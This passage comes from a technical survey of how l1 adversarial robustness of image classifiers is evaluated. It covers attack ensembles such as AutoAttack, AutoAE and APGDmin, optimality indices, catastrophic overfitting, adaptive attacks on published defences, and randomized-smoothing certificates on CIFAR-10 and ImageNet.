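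PDPGD ranked first among l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average AOI of 93.2%, and l1-APGD ranked second, with 90.9%. On ImageNet, l1-APGD ranked first with 98.0% and PDPGD second with 97.3%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine attacks.

Implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. The ART library's version of APGD scored only about 26% for l1 on CIFAR-10 because it used five random starts at each radius, where the original uses one, and so used up its query budget before it could try smaller radii. B&B, the strongest of the older attacks in the 2021 comparison, is among the worst here. The Foolbox library's version found an adversarial example for only 38% of the CIFAR-10 images, probably because B&B needs a misclassified image to start from.

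Limiting queries doesn't equalise running time. With a limit of 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, l1-APGD used about 1,530 and took 892 seconds, while PDPGD took 280 seconds.

### AutoAE, an earlier greedy method

Once a pool of attacks has run, the next step is to choose an ensemble from it that fits within a fixed number of queries. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) does this with a greedy algorithm called AutoAE, which starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the combination of attack and number of iterations that breaks the most additional images per iteration.

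Greedy selection works reasonably well here because an attack's contribution never grows as the ensemble gets larger. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that AutoAE reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same total number of iterations. The guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble.

AutoAE built one ensemble for l∞ and one for l2, each limited to 1,000 iterations, using a single CIFAR-10 model per norm. On 45 defences from RobustBench, the two ensembles did at least as well as the existing ensembles in all but one case, and in 29 cases they gave a lower robust accuracy than anyone had found before. This is good evidence that an ensemble chosen on an old model can work on newer ones. But AutoAE optimises for a single radius, and the paper does not include an l1 version.

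### The pool and APGDmin

Scionis and colleagues extended the greedy approach to whole curves and to l0 and l1. Their pool contains only minimum-norm attacks, since these give a distance for every image. For l1, the attacks are PDPGD, FMN, ALMA and a new one, APGDmin.

APGDmin removes the need to run APGD at one radius after another. It gives each image its own radius and adjusts it during a single run:

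1. The first radius is an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient at the original image. For l1 this uses the largest absolute entry of the gradient, as FAB does.
2. If the current image is misclassified, the radius shrinks towards the norm of the best change so far. Otherwise it grows. The adjustments get smaller over the run.
3. The step size changes in proportion to the radius.
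4. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best adversarial example.

The rule in step 2 comes from FMN, an attack that Pintor, Roli and colleagues designed to work for several norms with little tuning (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021). The l1 version of APGDmin keeps the parts that distinguish l1-APGD from ordinary APGD: sparse steps without momentum, the exact projection onto the ball and the pixel range, and the rule that adapts the number of coordinates.

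Scionis and colleagues ran each attack for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and recorded its best distance after every ten queries. For each attack, they added one targeted run for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and they added five random restarts for every attack except ALMA. They ran APGDmin with both the cross-entropy and the DLR loss. If every combination ran in full, the l1 pool contains 70 runs, which use 70,000 queries per image.

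The experiment used 1,000 images for each of 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. A random split assigned 17 models for choosing the ensemble and the other 13 for testing it.

### The greedy rule

An ensemble is a list of query budgets, one for each run in the pool, with zero for the runs it leaves out. The algorithm starts with all budgets at zero. At each step it considers raising any one budget q_a to a higher level q̂, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000, and computes

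$$\text{gain} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\text{after}) - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\text{before})}{\hat{q} - q_a},$$

where the bar means the average over the 17 training models. It makes the change with the largest gain and stops when nothing affordable improves the score. Two rules restrict the choice. A restart needs its base run to be in the ensemble, and a targeted run can't get more queries than the run aimed at the next more likely class.

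Suppose 100 queries of attack A would bring the average AOI to 0.80 and 1,000 queries would bring it to 0.95. The gains are 0.0080 and 0.00095 per query, so the algorithm first selects 100 queries of A. Another 900 queries of A would add 0.15, or 0.00017 per query. If 100 queries of attack B would add 0.03, or 0.0003 per query, the algorithm selects those next.

Dividing by the number of queries favours attacks that make quick progress, and the algorithm never removes an attack once it has added it. Liu and colleagues note that their greedy search can get stuck on a combination that is good but not the best, because it doesn't delete or exchange attacks. Scionis and colleagues also call their method a heuristic and claim no guarantee. The advantage of never removing attacks is that a larger ensemble always contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator who has used 4,000 queries can continue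 to 8,000 without starting again.

Selecting the ensemble requires no new attack runs, because it uses the distances already recorded. Producing those records takes most of the computation. For l1, 70 runs of 1,000 queries on 1,000 images and 17 models would come to about 1.2 billion queries. Scionis and colleagues list this offline computation as a limitation, though people who only use the finished ensembles don't have to repeat it.

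### The three l1 ensembles

The algorithm produced these l1 ensembles. The numbers are queries per image, and "restarts" gives the total over all restarts of the attack above.

| Run | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| – restarts | 900 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| APGDmin, DLR | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| – restarts | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| PDPGD | 400 | 600 | 600 |
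| – restarts | 400 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| FMN | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| – restarts | 200 | 200 | 200 |

APGDmin gets nearly three-quarters of the queries at the lowest budget and exactly three-quarters at the other two. ALMA and targeted runs get none, although AA devotes half of its l1-APGD budget to targeted runs. FMN stays at 100 queries per run, perhaps because it converges quickly and perhaps because it was selected early for needing few queries. When the budget rises from 8,000 to 12,000 queries, all of the extra queries go to restarts.

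AA, by contrast, reserves most of its possible queries for FAB and the Square Attack. The new ensembles have no substitute for the Square Attack as protection against masked gradients.

### Results on the held-out models

AA gives only one robust accuracy per radius, so it has no AOI by itself. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii for each model (nine percentiles of the frontier's distances, plus the reference radius) and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows the AOI of this curve, followed by robust accuracy at the reference radius, which is 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. Stronger attacks have higher AOI and lower robust accuracy. All numbers except the query counts are percentages. "C" models are for CIFAR-10 and "I" models are for ImageNet.

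| Held-out model | AOI: AA | AOI: 4,000 | AOI: 12,000 | Accuracy: AA | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | AA's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 (Chen) | 97.54 | 97.98 | 99.19 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 1,271 |
| C4 (Cui) | 97.57 | 97.83 | 99.07 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1,230 |
| C6 (Gowal) | 97.33 | 97.95 | 99.00 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1,100 |
| C10 (Rade) | 97.53 | 96.58 | 98.77 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 733 |
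| C12 (Rebuffi) | 97.76 | 97.80 | 98.97 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 1,644 |
| C16 (Zhong) | 99.22 | 98.52 | 99.22 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 219 |
| C18 (Engstrom) | 98.17 | 97.48 | 98.78 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 667 |
| C19 (Wang) | 97.41 | 97.59 | 98.90 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 1,324 |
| I3 (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 96.26 | 97.08 | 98.31 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 32.9 | 32.0 | 3,590 |
| I6 (Engstrom) | 98.36 | 98.40 | 99.04 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 821 |
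| I8 (Salman) | 98.38 | 98.24 | 99.04 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 453 |
| I9 (Singh) | 97.93 | 97.87 | 98.83 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 3,682 |
| I10 (Singh) | 98.31 | 98.44 | 99.15 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 3,605 |

The ensemble matches or beats AA in AOI on 8 of the 13 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The count at 4,000 slightly overstates the ensemble's advantage, since the average AOI is 97.83% for both. At 12,000 queries, the ensemble's average rises to 98.94%.

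At the reference radius, the ensemble needs more queries to match AA. It matches or beats AA on 2 models with 4,000 queries, 7 with 8,000 and 10 with 12,000. With 4,000 queries, its robust accuracy is on average 0.9 points higher than AA's, a difference in AA's favour. With 12,000, it is on average 0.6 points lower, with a standard deviation of 0.7 across models. The differences at this budget range from 2.5 points lower on I3 to 0.3 points higher on C12.

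The choice of ensemble seems to carry over to unseen models. For every norm and budget, average AOI on the held-out models is within 0.4 points of that on the training models. The results under the other norms vary more. At the reference radius and 12,000 queries, the l2 ensemble matches or beats AA on all 13 held-out models, by 1.5 points on average. The l∞ ensemble does so on only 5 and is 0.2 points behind on average.

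None of the 13 held-out models was trained against l1 changes. Twelve were trained against l∞ changes and one against l0 changes. The only two models in the study with l1 training, C8 and C9, were both in the group used to choose the ensemble. The test therefore doesn't show how well the ensemble does on a new model claimed to be robust to l1 changes.

### Models where AA stays ahead

The training models include the six with the highest l1 robustness on CIFAR-10. The table shows their robust accuracy at ε = 12:

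| Training model | Norms in training | AA | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | AA's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 (Jiang) | l1 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 5,179 |
| C11 (Rade) | l2 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 4,362 |
| C9 (Maini) | l1, l2, l∞ | 41.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 4,195 |
| C13 (Sehwag) | l2 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 3,535 |
| C2 (Augustin) | l2 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 3,219 |
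| C5 (Engstrom) | l2 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 2,736 |

C5 is the clearest case against the new ensemble. After 12,000 queries the ensemble leaves a robust accuracy of 27.1%, while AA leaves 26.2% with fewer than a quarter as many. AA must therefore have broken at least nine images that the ensemble missed, even though C5 was one of the models used to choose the ensemble. AA also has the higher AOI on C5, 99.32% against 98.86%. It stays ahead on C11 and C13 too, and so on three of the four l2-trained models. The study does not explain why.

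On the l1-trained C8, the ensemble beats AA by only 0.3 points, or three images out of 1,000. On Augustin's model, the ensemble gives a robust accuracy 1.8 points lower than AA's 31.0%. Croce and Hein reported the same 31.0% in 2021 for an l2-trained model by Augustin. If the two networks are the same, that figure was at least 1.8 points too high on the images tested here.

The 12,000-query ensemble matches or beats AA on 20 of the 30 models at the reference radius. As with AA and WC, combining the ensemble and AA image by image gives the tightest bound.

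### Are the budgets comparable?

The ensembles labelled 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 use that many queries. AA uses at most 9,250 because it stops at the first success. On the held-out models it used between 219 and 3,682 queries per image, so even the smallest ensemble used more queries than AA on every model.

On nine of the 30 models, AA used between 3,500 and 5,200 queries, roughly as many as the smallest ensemble. At the reference radius, that ensemble beats AA on one model (C9), ties on another (C8), and is weaker on the other seven by 0.7 to 2.1 points. This suggests that much of the ensemble's lead at 12,000 queries comes from extra computation. Scionis and colleagues object, with some justification, that comparing at one radius favours AA, because they allocate queries to cover the whole curve while AA uses all its queries on that one radius.

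For a whole curve, the ensemble needs far fewer queries than AA. AA needs about 5,000 queries per image at a radius where half of the images survive, as on C8. Nine radii spread evenly over the curve would therefore take roughly 45,000, nearly four times as many as the largest ensemble uses. For a single figure at ε = 12, AA can give a similar bound with fewer queries than the ensemble, but an evaluator who wants the robustness at every radius should use minimum-norm attacks.

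### How much does the AOI prove?

An AOI of 98.94% means that the ensemble, with 12,000 queries, recovers nearly everything that the full pool found. It gives little information about what the pool missed, because the frontier comes from the same attacks that supply the ensemble. If APGDmin and the others all fail on an image, the frontier distance for that image is too large, and the failure does not lower the ensemble's AOI.

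The earlier toy example shows how the AOI depends on the pool of attacks. Attacks A and B together match the frontier and have an AOI of 1. If a third attack that needs distances of 1, 3 and 5 joins the pool, the frontier drops to these values and ε_min falls to 5. The AOI of A and B together becomes (5 − 3.33)/(5 − 3) ≈ 0.83, although A and B have not changed.

Croce and Hein had kept their baseline separate from AA for this reason. The 2026 study reverses the arrangement by leaving AA out of the pool, so AA can find smaller changes than the frontier contains, and its AOI could in principle exceed 1. The pool also lacks B&B, AA's strongest single rival in 2021. Adding B&B, with a suitable starting image, would test how tight the l1 frontier is.

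Reconstructing AA's curve adds another uncertainty. Where a robustness curve flattens as the radius grows, a straight line between two measured points lies above it. Suppose AA would leave 20%, 12% and 10% accuracy at three equally spaced radii, but the evaluator measures only the first and third. The line gives 15% at the middle radius instead of 12%, so AA looks weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, the error makes AA look stronger. Such errors could matter at 12,000 queries, where the average AOI scores differ by only 1.1 points. If the area under AA's curve were a quarter of the maximum Cε_min, an error of about 3% in that area would shift its AOI by one point. The accuracies at the reference radius don't have this problem, because AA ran at that radius.

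Finally, the pool contains no black-box attacks, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. On a model like Xiao's, where the Square Attack was far stronger than most gradient attacks, an ensemble of gradient attacks could score close to 100% against a frontier of gradient attacks and still overestimate robust accuracy by tens of points. They suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool, which is possible because the method needs only a distance for each image.

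All of these comparisons come from the group that designed the ensembles. Pintor, Biggio and Roli worked on FMN, AttackBench and the 2026 study.

### Rejecting a model early

Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save queries when comparing defences. Suppose an established model A already has a curve from the 12,000-query ensemble, and the evaluator attacks a new model B with the 4,000-query ensemble on the same images. If B's curve is already below A's at every radius, the evaluator can stop, because more queries cannot raise it. In their l∞ example, the evaluator can reject Maini's model C9 in favour of Gowal's C6 after a third of the full budget.

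The argument is right that B would still lose to A in a full comparison under the same procedure, because B's curve can't be higher at 12,000 queries than at 4,000. But this doesn't prove that B is less robust. A's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack from outside the ensemble could lower it below B's.

An evaluator who trusted published l1 figures would have made this kind of error, preferring Xu and Yang's model to Madaan's even though Madaan's proved far more robust under AA. The example is extreme because the original evaluations used different attacks, but a shared ensemble can also be weaker on one model than on another. Before rejecting a model, the evaluator should check that the established model holds up against attacks of a different kind, including at least one black-box attack.

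### Ranking defences without choosing a radius

The same distances can be used to rank models. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that the ensemble needs on any model in a stated group. They call the robustness curve given by these distances the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under this frontier.

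No model's distance can exceed the frontier's, so the area under a model's curve is its average distance over all images. The DOI therefore depends on how large a change the attack needs on average, rather than on how many images are still correctly classified at ε = 12. These two measures can rank models differently. A model with distances 13, 13 and 13 classifies all three images correctly at a radius of 12. One with distances 2, 2 and 60 classifies only one correctly, but has the higher average and so the higher DOI.

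With the 12,000-query ensemble, the leading models for l1 are:

| CIFAR-10 | DOI (%) | Accuracy at ε = 12 (%) | ImageNet | DOI (%) | Accuracy at ε = 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 (Jiang) | 81.9 | 51.7 | I4 (Singh) | 81.6 | 40.7 |
| C11 (Rade) | 64.1 | 43.6 | I9 (Singh) | 74.1 | 35.7 |
| C9 (Maini) | 60.0 | 40.3 | I2 (Debenedetti) | 71.5 | 36.1 |
| C13 (Sehwag) | 55.0 | 34.5 | I10 (Singh) | 69.3 | 34.6 |
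| C2 (Augustin) | 49.2 | 29.2 | I3 (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 57.6 | 32.0 |
| C5 (Engstrom) | 46.4 | 27.1 | I1 (Chen) | 21.9 | 8.1 |

The l1-trained C8 leads by a wide margin. Rade's l2-trained C11 comes second, ahead of C9, whose training included l1.

The case for ranking models without a fixed radius is stronger in other norms than in l1. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AA's ranking. Under l1, the DOI ranks the CIFAR-10 models in nearly the same order as robust accuracy at ε = 12. Apart from ties, only two pairs of neighbours swap places (C1 with C12, and C10 with C18). On ImageNet, also, only two pairs of neighbours swap (I2 with I9, and I5 with I8).

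The order also hardly depends on the number of queries. From 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the only change in the l1 rankings is the loss of a tie between C19 and C20. This suggests that the ranking is stable under this set of attacks, but it would be just as stable if all the attacks shared a weakness. The DOI percentages also depend on which models are compared. A new model that is much more robust on some images would raise the defence frontier and lower every other model's DOI, without changing the order among them.

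## How far the true value may lie below the reported one

When every attack in a comparison misses the same adversarial examples, their robustness estimates agree but are all too high. This is a particular risk when a model has learned to resist the kind of search the evaluator uses, or when a defence has an unusual component that standard attacks can't handle. Running more attacks may reduce the error but can't show how much of it remains. Showing that requires a proof for each image that no permitted change alters the label.

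### Overfitting to the training attack

A model may learn to resist only the attack used in its training. In 2020, Wong and colleagues described an abrupt form of this under l∞, which they called catastrophic overfitting. When they trained models with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, robustness to PGD dropped suddenly partway through training, though the models still resisted FGSM.

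Under l1, training with even a ten-step attack can cause catastrophic overfitting. The classifier that Croce and Hein trained with SLIDE was at first robust to both SLIDE and l1-APGD. Near iteration 4,000 its robustness to l1-APGD collapsed, but it still appeared robust to SLIDE. An evaluator who attacked fresh test images with SLIDE would therefore have missed the problem, whereas ordinary overfitting shows up as a gap between performance on training and test images.

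In the ten-step l1-APGD runs that avoided the collapse, the attack reset the number of coordinates after every step, starting from 5% of them (about 154), so the model was trained on changes of varying sparsity. Croce and Hein hypothesize that SLIDE causes the collapse because its changes always have similar sparsity, which leaves much of the threat model out of training. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with a fixed number of coordinates, and they addressed it by varying the number at random and taking 20 steps. But the hypothesis doesn't fit well with SLIDE's success at a fixed 5%, which offers no more variety than 1%, so the low number of coordinates may matter more than the lack of variation.

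Jiang, Liu and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They report that catastrophic overfitting is more likely under l1 than under l2 or l∞, and blame the rule that moves only the coordinates with the largest gradients. This rule strongly favours sparse changes, so the model may overfit to these and become vulnerable to denser ones.

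Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes one gradient step per image and drops the selection of coordinates:

$$\delta \leftarrow P\!\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right),$$

where P projects onto an l1 ball. Each coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient. With gradient (4, 3, 0) and α = 1, the step is (0.8, 0.6, 0), whereas a rule that picks only the top coordinate would leave the second one unchanged. Jiang and colleagues set α to √ε and train with twice the radius used in testing. The larger radius matters a great deal. For testing at ε = 12, training at 12 gave 69.7% clean and 38.2% robust accuracy, while training at 24 gave 76.1% and 50.3%.

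The table compares the robust accuracy of eight training methods under AutoAttack (AA), in per cent, and gives their training time on CIFAR-10. "AutoPGD" is training with APGD, and the other rows are methods that need less computation. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.77 | 2.58 | 42.18 | – |
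| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27 | 0.67 | 38.03 | 46.74 |
| NuAT | 48.35 | 1.01 | 36.46 | 45.82 |
| ATTA | 46.57 | 0.67 | 33.74 | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.21 | 0.65 | 35.79 | 30.28 |
| Grad-Align | 36.38 | 1.52 | 33.19 | – |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29 | 0.76 | 33.23 | 36.64 |
| AdaAT | 31.84 | 0.88 | 28.64 | 28.62 |

Fast-EG-l1 ranks first among the fast methods. AutoPGD is 5.5 points better on CIFAR-10 but takes almost four times as long, and its lead is the least certain result in the table. AA finds most of its l1 adversarial examples with l1-APGD, so the AutoPGD model was trained and tested against nearly the same attack. On the comparable model of 2021, attacks from outside AA lowered AA's figure by 0.6 points. The same check would be useful here and would have to include attacks that make dense changes.

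A 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues offers some reassurance about Jiang and colleagues' models. It included one of them, C8, and its largest ensemble lowered AA's figure for that model by only 0.3 points. However, three-quarters of the ensemble's queries go to APGDmin, which chooses coordinates in much the same way as l1-APGD.

Shirian and colleagues give some evidence of how easily such attacks can overlook dense changes, using networks without adversarial training. On a CIFAR-100 network at an l1 radius of 4, l1-APGD had a success rate of 97.4%. The rate rose to 98.3% when they limited the change in each colour value to 2/255, which means the attack must alter at least 510 values to use its full budget. Across all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset that they tested at their main radii, a limit of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. Dense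 adversarial examples are therefore common on ordinary networks, and a search that favours sparse ones misses some of them.

Such limits weakened l1-APGD on adversarially trained models, but they could still help there if an evaluator runs the attack both with and without the limit and takes the pointwise worst case.

Research on l0 attacks suggests that choosing which coordinates to perturb is a problem beyond l1 as well. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trace catastrophic overfitting in one-step l0 training to an attack that perturbs the wrong places in the image. They also find that the loss surface is more uneven in l0 training than in l1, l2 or l∞ training, and they smooth the loss as a remedy. These results are not direct evidence about l1 robust accuracy, but they make it less surprising that changing the training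 attack can decide whether an l1 model is robust at all.

The error from this source can be as large as the reported figure. The SLIDE-trained classifier is the extreme case, but Maini and colleagues' model trained on l1 PGD alone also lost nearly all of its apparent robustness once they added other attacks. In a 2020 study of gated batch normalisation, which Croce and Hein cite, a model trained with l1 PGD had less than half the robust accuracy under B&B that it had under l1 PGD. A reported value is therefore suspect whenever the attack used to train the model is also the strongest one in the test.

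### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, but the new attacks circumvented all thirteen defences and reduced their accuracy substantially below the claimed values.

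Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attacks might have failed, and wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimise. If an attempt failed, they used what they learned to revise the loss. The final attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

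One of the thirteen was the k-winners-take-all defence by Xiao and colleagues, which Tramèr and colleagues attacked under l∞ at a radius of 8/255. The original paper claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. It had used gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and adversarial examples generated on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

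They then plotted the scores near a clean image and found flat stretches separated by the sudden jumps that this activation function causes.

A staircase-shaped loss shows how to get around this. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1 each time the position along a line increases by 0.1, and is flat in between. The gradient is zero on every stair, so it gives an attack no direction in which to increase the loss. But the loss half a unit to the right is 1.0 higher than the loss half a unit to the left, which gives the correct overall slope.

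The final attack used the same principle, estimating the average slope around the current image at each step from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives a ResNet-18 far more than 0.16% accuracy at this radius, so the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

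These figures don't carry over to the l1 evaluation, in which AA left 16.9% robust accuracy, because that test used a different network, a DenseNet-121, and a different set of permitted changes. But an evaluator could also use averaged slopes in an l1 attack. Croce and Hein describe the model as known to be non-robust, so 16.9% is probably well above its true l1 robust accuracy. With 20,000 copies and 100 steps, the averaging takes at least two million queries per image, more than 200 times AA's maximum. Without black-box attacks, the 2026 ensembles would probably do worse than AA on such a model.

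Another of the thirteen defences shows that a larger budget isn't always the answer. Roth and colleagues add random noise to an image and reject it if the class scores shift in an abnormal way. Standard attacks produce two kinds of adversarial example, and the test can catch both:

- PGD keeps raising the loss after the label is wrong, so its results have abnormally high confidence, which noise then reduces.
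- Minimum-norm attacks stop just beyond the decision boundary, so noise often flips the label back.

AA contains both types of search, in APGD and FAB. More iterations would give higher-confidence results from APGD and results closer to the boundary from FAB, but neither change would help against this detector.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and searched for a change to the input that reproduced the clean image's scores. The classifier mislabeled every image changed this way. The original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at an l∞ radius of 8/255. Against this attack, the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. When the attack also averaged over the noise during its search, the detector caught none.

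The weak point may also be a trivial detail. One defence passed its scores through log(exp(y)), which equals y but produces unstable gradients in computer arithmetic. Removing the step broke the defence. A generative classifier used so few random samples that it misclassified the same clean image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit an image repeatedly until it was misclassified. A person who reads the code can find such problems quickly, but AA tests every model the same way.

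Adaptive attacks succeeded against all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose, but this does not mean that every published defence fails. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, and several combined unusual components that an adaptive attack could exploit. A standard network with ordinary adversarial training has no detector or discontinuous layer to get around, so AA's estimate is likely to be closer to the true value there, as long as the model hasn't overfitted to the attacks in the ensemble.

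The study also supports the use of fixed ensembles. The designers of these defences had all the necessary tools, and most tried to write adaptive attacks, yet their evaluations were still too weak. Some reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Testing with adaptive attacks therefore does not guarantee a good evaluation, because the result depends on the skill and persistence of whoever runs the test. AA applies the same minimum test to every defence. If it breaks a model, the claim of robustness fails without anyone having to design a special attack.

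Without this common minimum, a defence that experts spend weeks attacking may look worse than one tested with AA alone, simply because its test was stricter.

### Certified lower bounds

A certificate for an image is a radius ρ with a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance ρ of it. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose ρ is at least ε. All of these images are robust at ε, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

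Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, reported that randomised smoothing was then the only certification method that scaled to ImageNet. The method uses an ordinary network, the base classifier, to label many noisy copies of an image, and takes the majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight l2 guarantee for Gaussian noise. For l1, Lee and colleagues used uniform noise, which adds an independent random amount between −λ and λ to each colour value.

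Let p_A(x) be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to class A. Lee and colleagues' theorem limits how quickly this share can change:

$$|p_A(x) - p_A(x')| \le \frac{\|x - x'\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

If A is the leading class and B the runner-up, an adversary who changes the image by a total of r can lower p_A by at most r/(2λ) and raise p_B by at most the same amount. A stays ahead as long as

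$$r < \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

With λ = 5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 4%, no change with an l1 norm below 4.3 can alter the label. The certified radius can't exceed λ, even when the vote is unanimous.

Nobody can average over all possible noise in practice, so Yang and colleagues, who had the best l1 certificates before 2021, used 64 noisy copies to guess the leading class and then 100,000 to find a lower limit for its share. Their certificates hold with high probability, not with certainty. Instead of estimating p_B, they assumed the worst case, p_B = 1 − p_A. In the example, this assumption reduces the radius from 4.3 to 4.0, even without sampling error. For a class that leads by 45% to 20%, the assumption gives no certificate, while the full formula gives a radius of 1.25.

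### Smoothing without random samples

Levine and Feizi replace added noise with random thresholds. For each colour value, their method draws a threshold s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5 in the basic version. If s is below 1, s splits the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the interval that contains the colour value. If s is 1 or more, the range is not split and the classifier receives 0.5.

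Suppose an adversary raises a colour value from 0.3 to 0.5. The base classifier's input changes only if the threshold falls between these two numbers, which has probability 0.2/(2λ). The probability that any threshold falls in such a gap is at most the sum of these probabilities over all colour values, which is ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) for a total change δ. At most this share of the votes can change, which gives the same guarantee as before. The method suits l1 because the probabilities for separate colour values add up in the same way as their absolute changes.

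The sum is a valid upper limit even if the thresholds depend on one another, whereas the proof for additive uniform noise needs independent noise in each coordinate. Levine and Feizi use dependent thresholds to remove the randomness. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, i/255, so only the 2λ × 255 thresholds halfway between levels matter. One can give each coordinate a fixed offset and move all the thresholds together, returning to the start of the range after the end, so that each threshold takes every possible value exactly once. The resulting vote is exact, so the certificate is certain and can use p_B as well as p_A.

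They report substantially larger certified radii than earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with less computation. They attribute the gain partly to exact votes and partly to the base classifier being more accurate on split images than on noisy ones.

An l1 radius of 12 is still very hard to certify. The next table, derived from the formulas above, shows what it takes to certify three radii on CIFAR-10 when the leading class is 80 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. "Informative values" are the colour values, out of 3,072, that have a threshold below 1 on average. All the others look uniformly grey to the base classifier.

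| Radius | λ | Informative values per copy | Copies for an exact vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1,229 | 637 |
| 4 | 5 | 307 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 15 | 102 | 7,650 |

At a radius of 12, the base classifier would have to recognise the object from about 102 colour values, each reduced to whether it lies above or below a random threshold, and be right on almost every copy. The number of copies is manageable, but the severe loss of information is a good reason for research on l1 certificates to concentrate on smaller radii than research on attacks.

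### The pixel range again

The certificates above limit only the l1 norm of the perturbation and ignore the requirement that the altered image stay in [0,1]^d, so they also guard against changes an adversary cannot make. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives formulas that use this requirement and reports significantly larger certified radii with the same classifier and noise. Ignoring the pixel range therefore makes the lower bound from certificates too low, just as it makes the upper bound from attacks too high.

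A simple calculation with independent uniform noise shows why the range helps. Take λ = 12 and a total change of 12. If the adversary could put all of it on one colour value, the noisy copies of the original and altered images would overlap by only 1 − 12/24 = 50%. Each share could then move by 50 percentage points, and even a unanimous vote would not certify the label. But no colour value can change by more than 1, so the adversary has to spread the change over at least 12 of them. The overlap is then at least

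$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{24}\right)^{12} \approx 60\%,$$

and a lead of just over 80 points is enough for a certificate at radius 12.

The pixel range also affects what an l2 certificate guarantees in l1. If no pixel value changes by more than 1, the squared l2 norm of the change is at most its l1 norm, so an l2 certificate of radius √12 ≈ 3.46 would cover every permitted l1 change at ε = 12. That is almost seven times the customary l2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which guarantees an l1 radius of only 0.5.

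### When the two bounds meet the same model

If a certificate and an attack apply to the same classifier, the true robust accuracy lies between them:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ R(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

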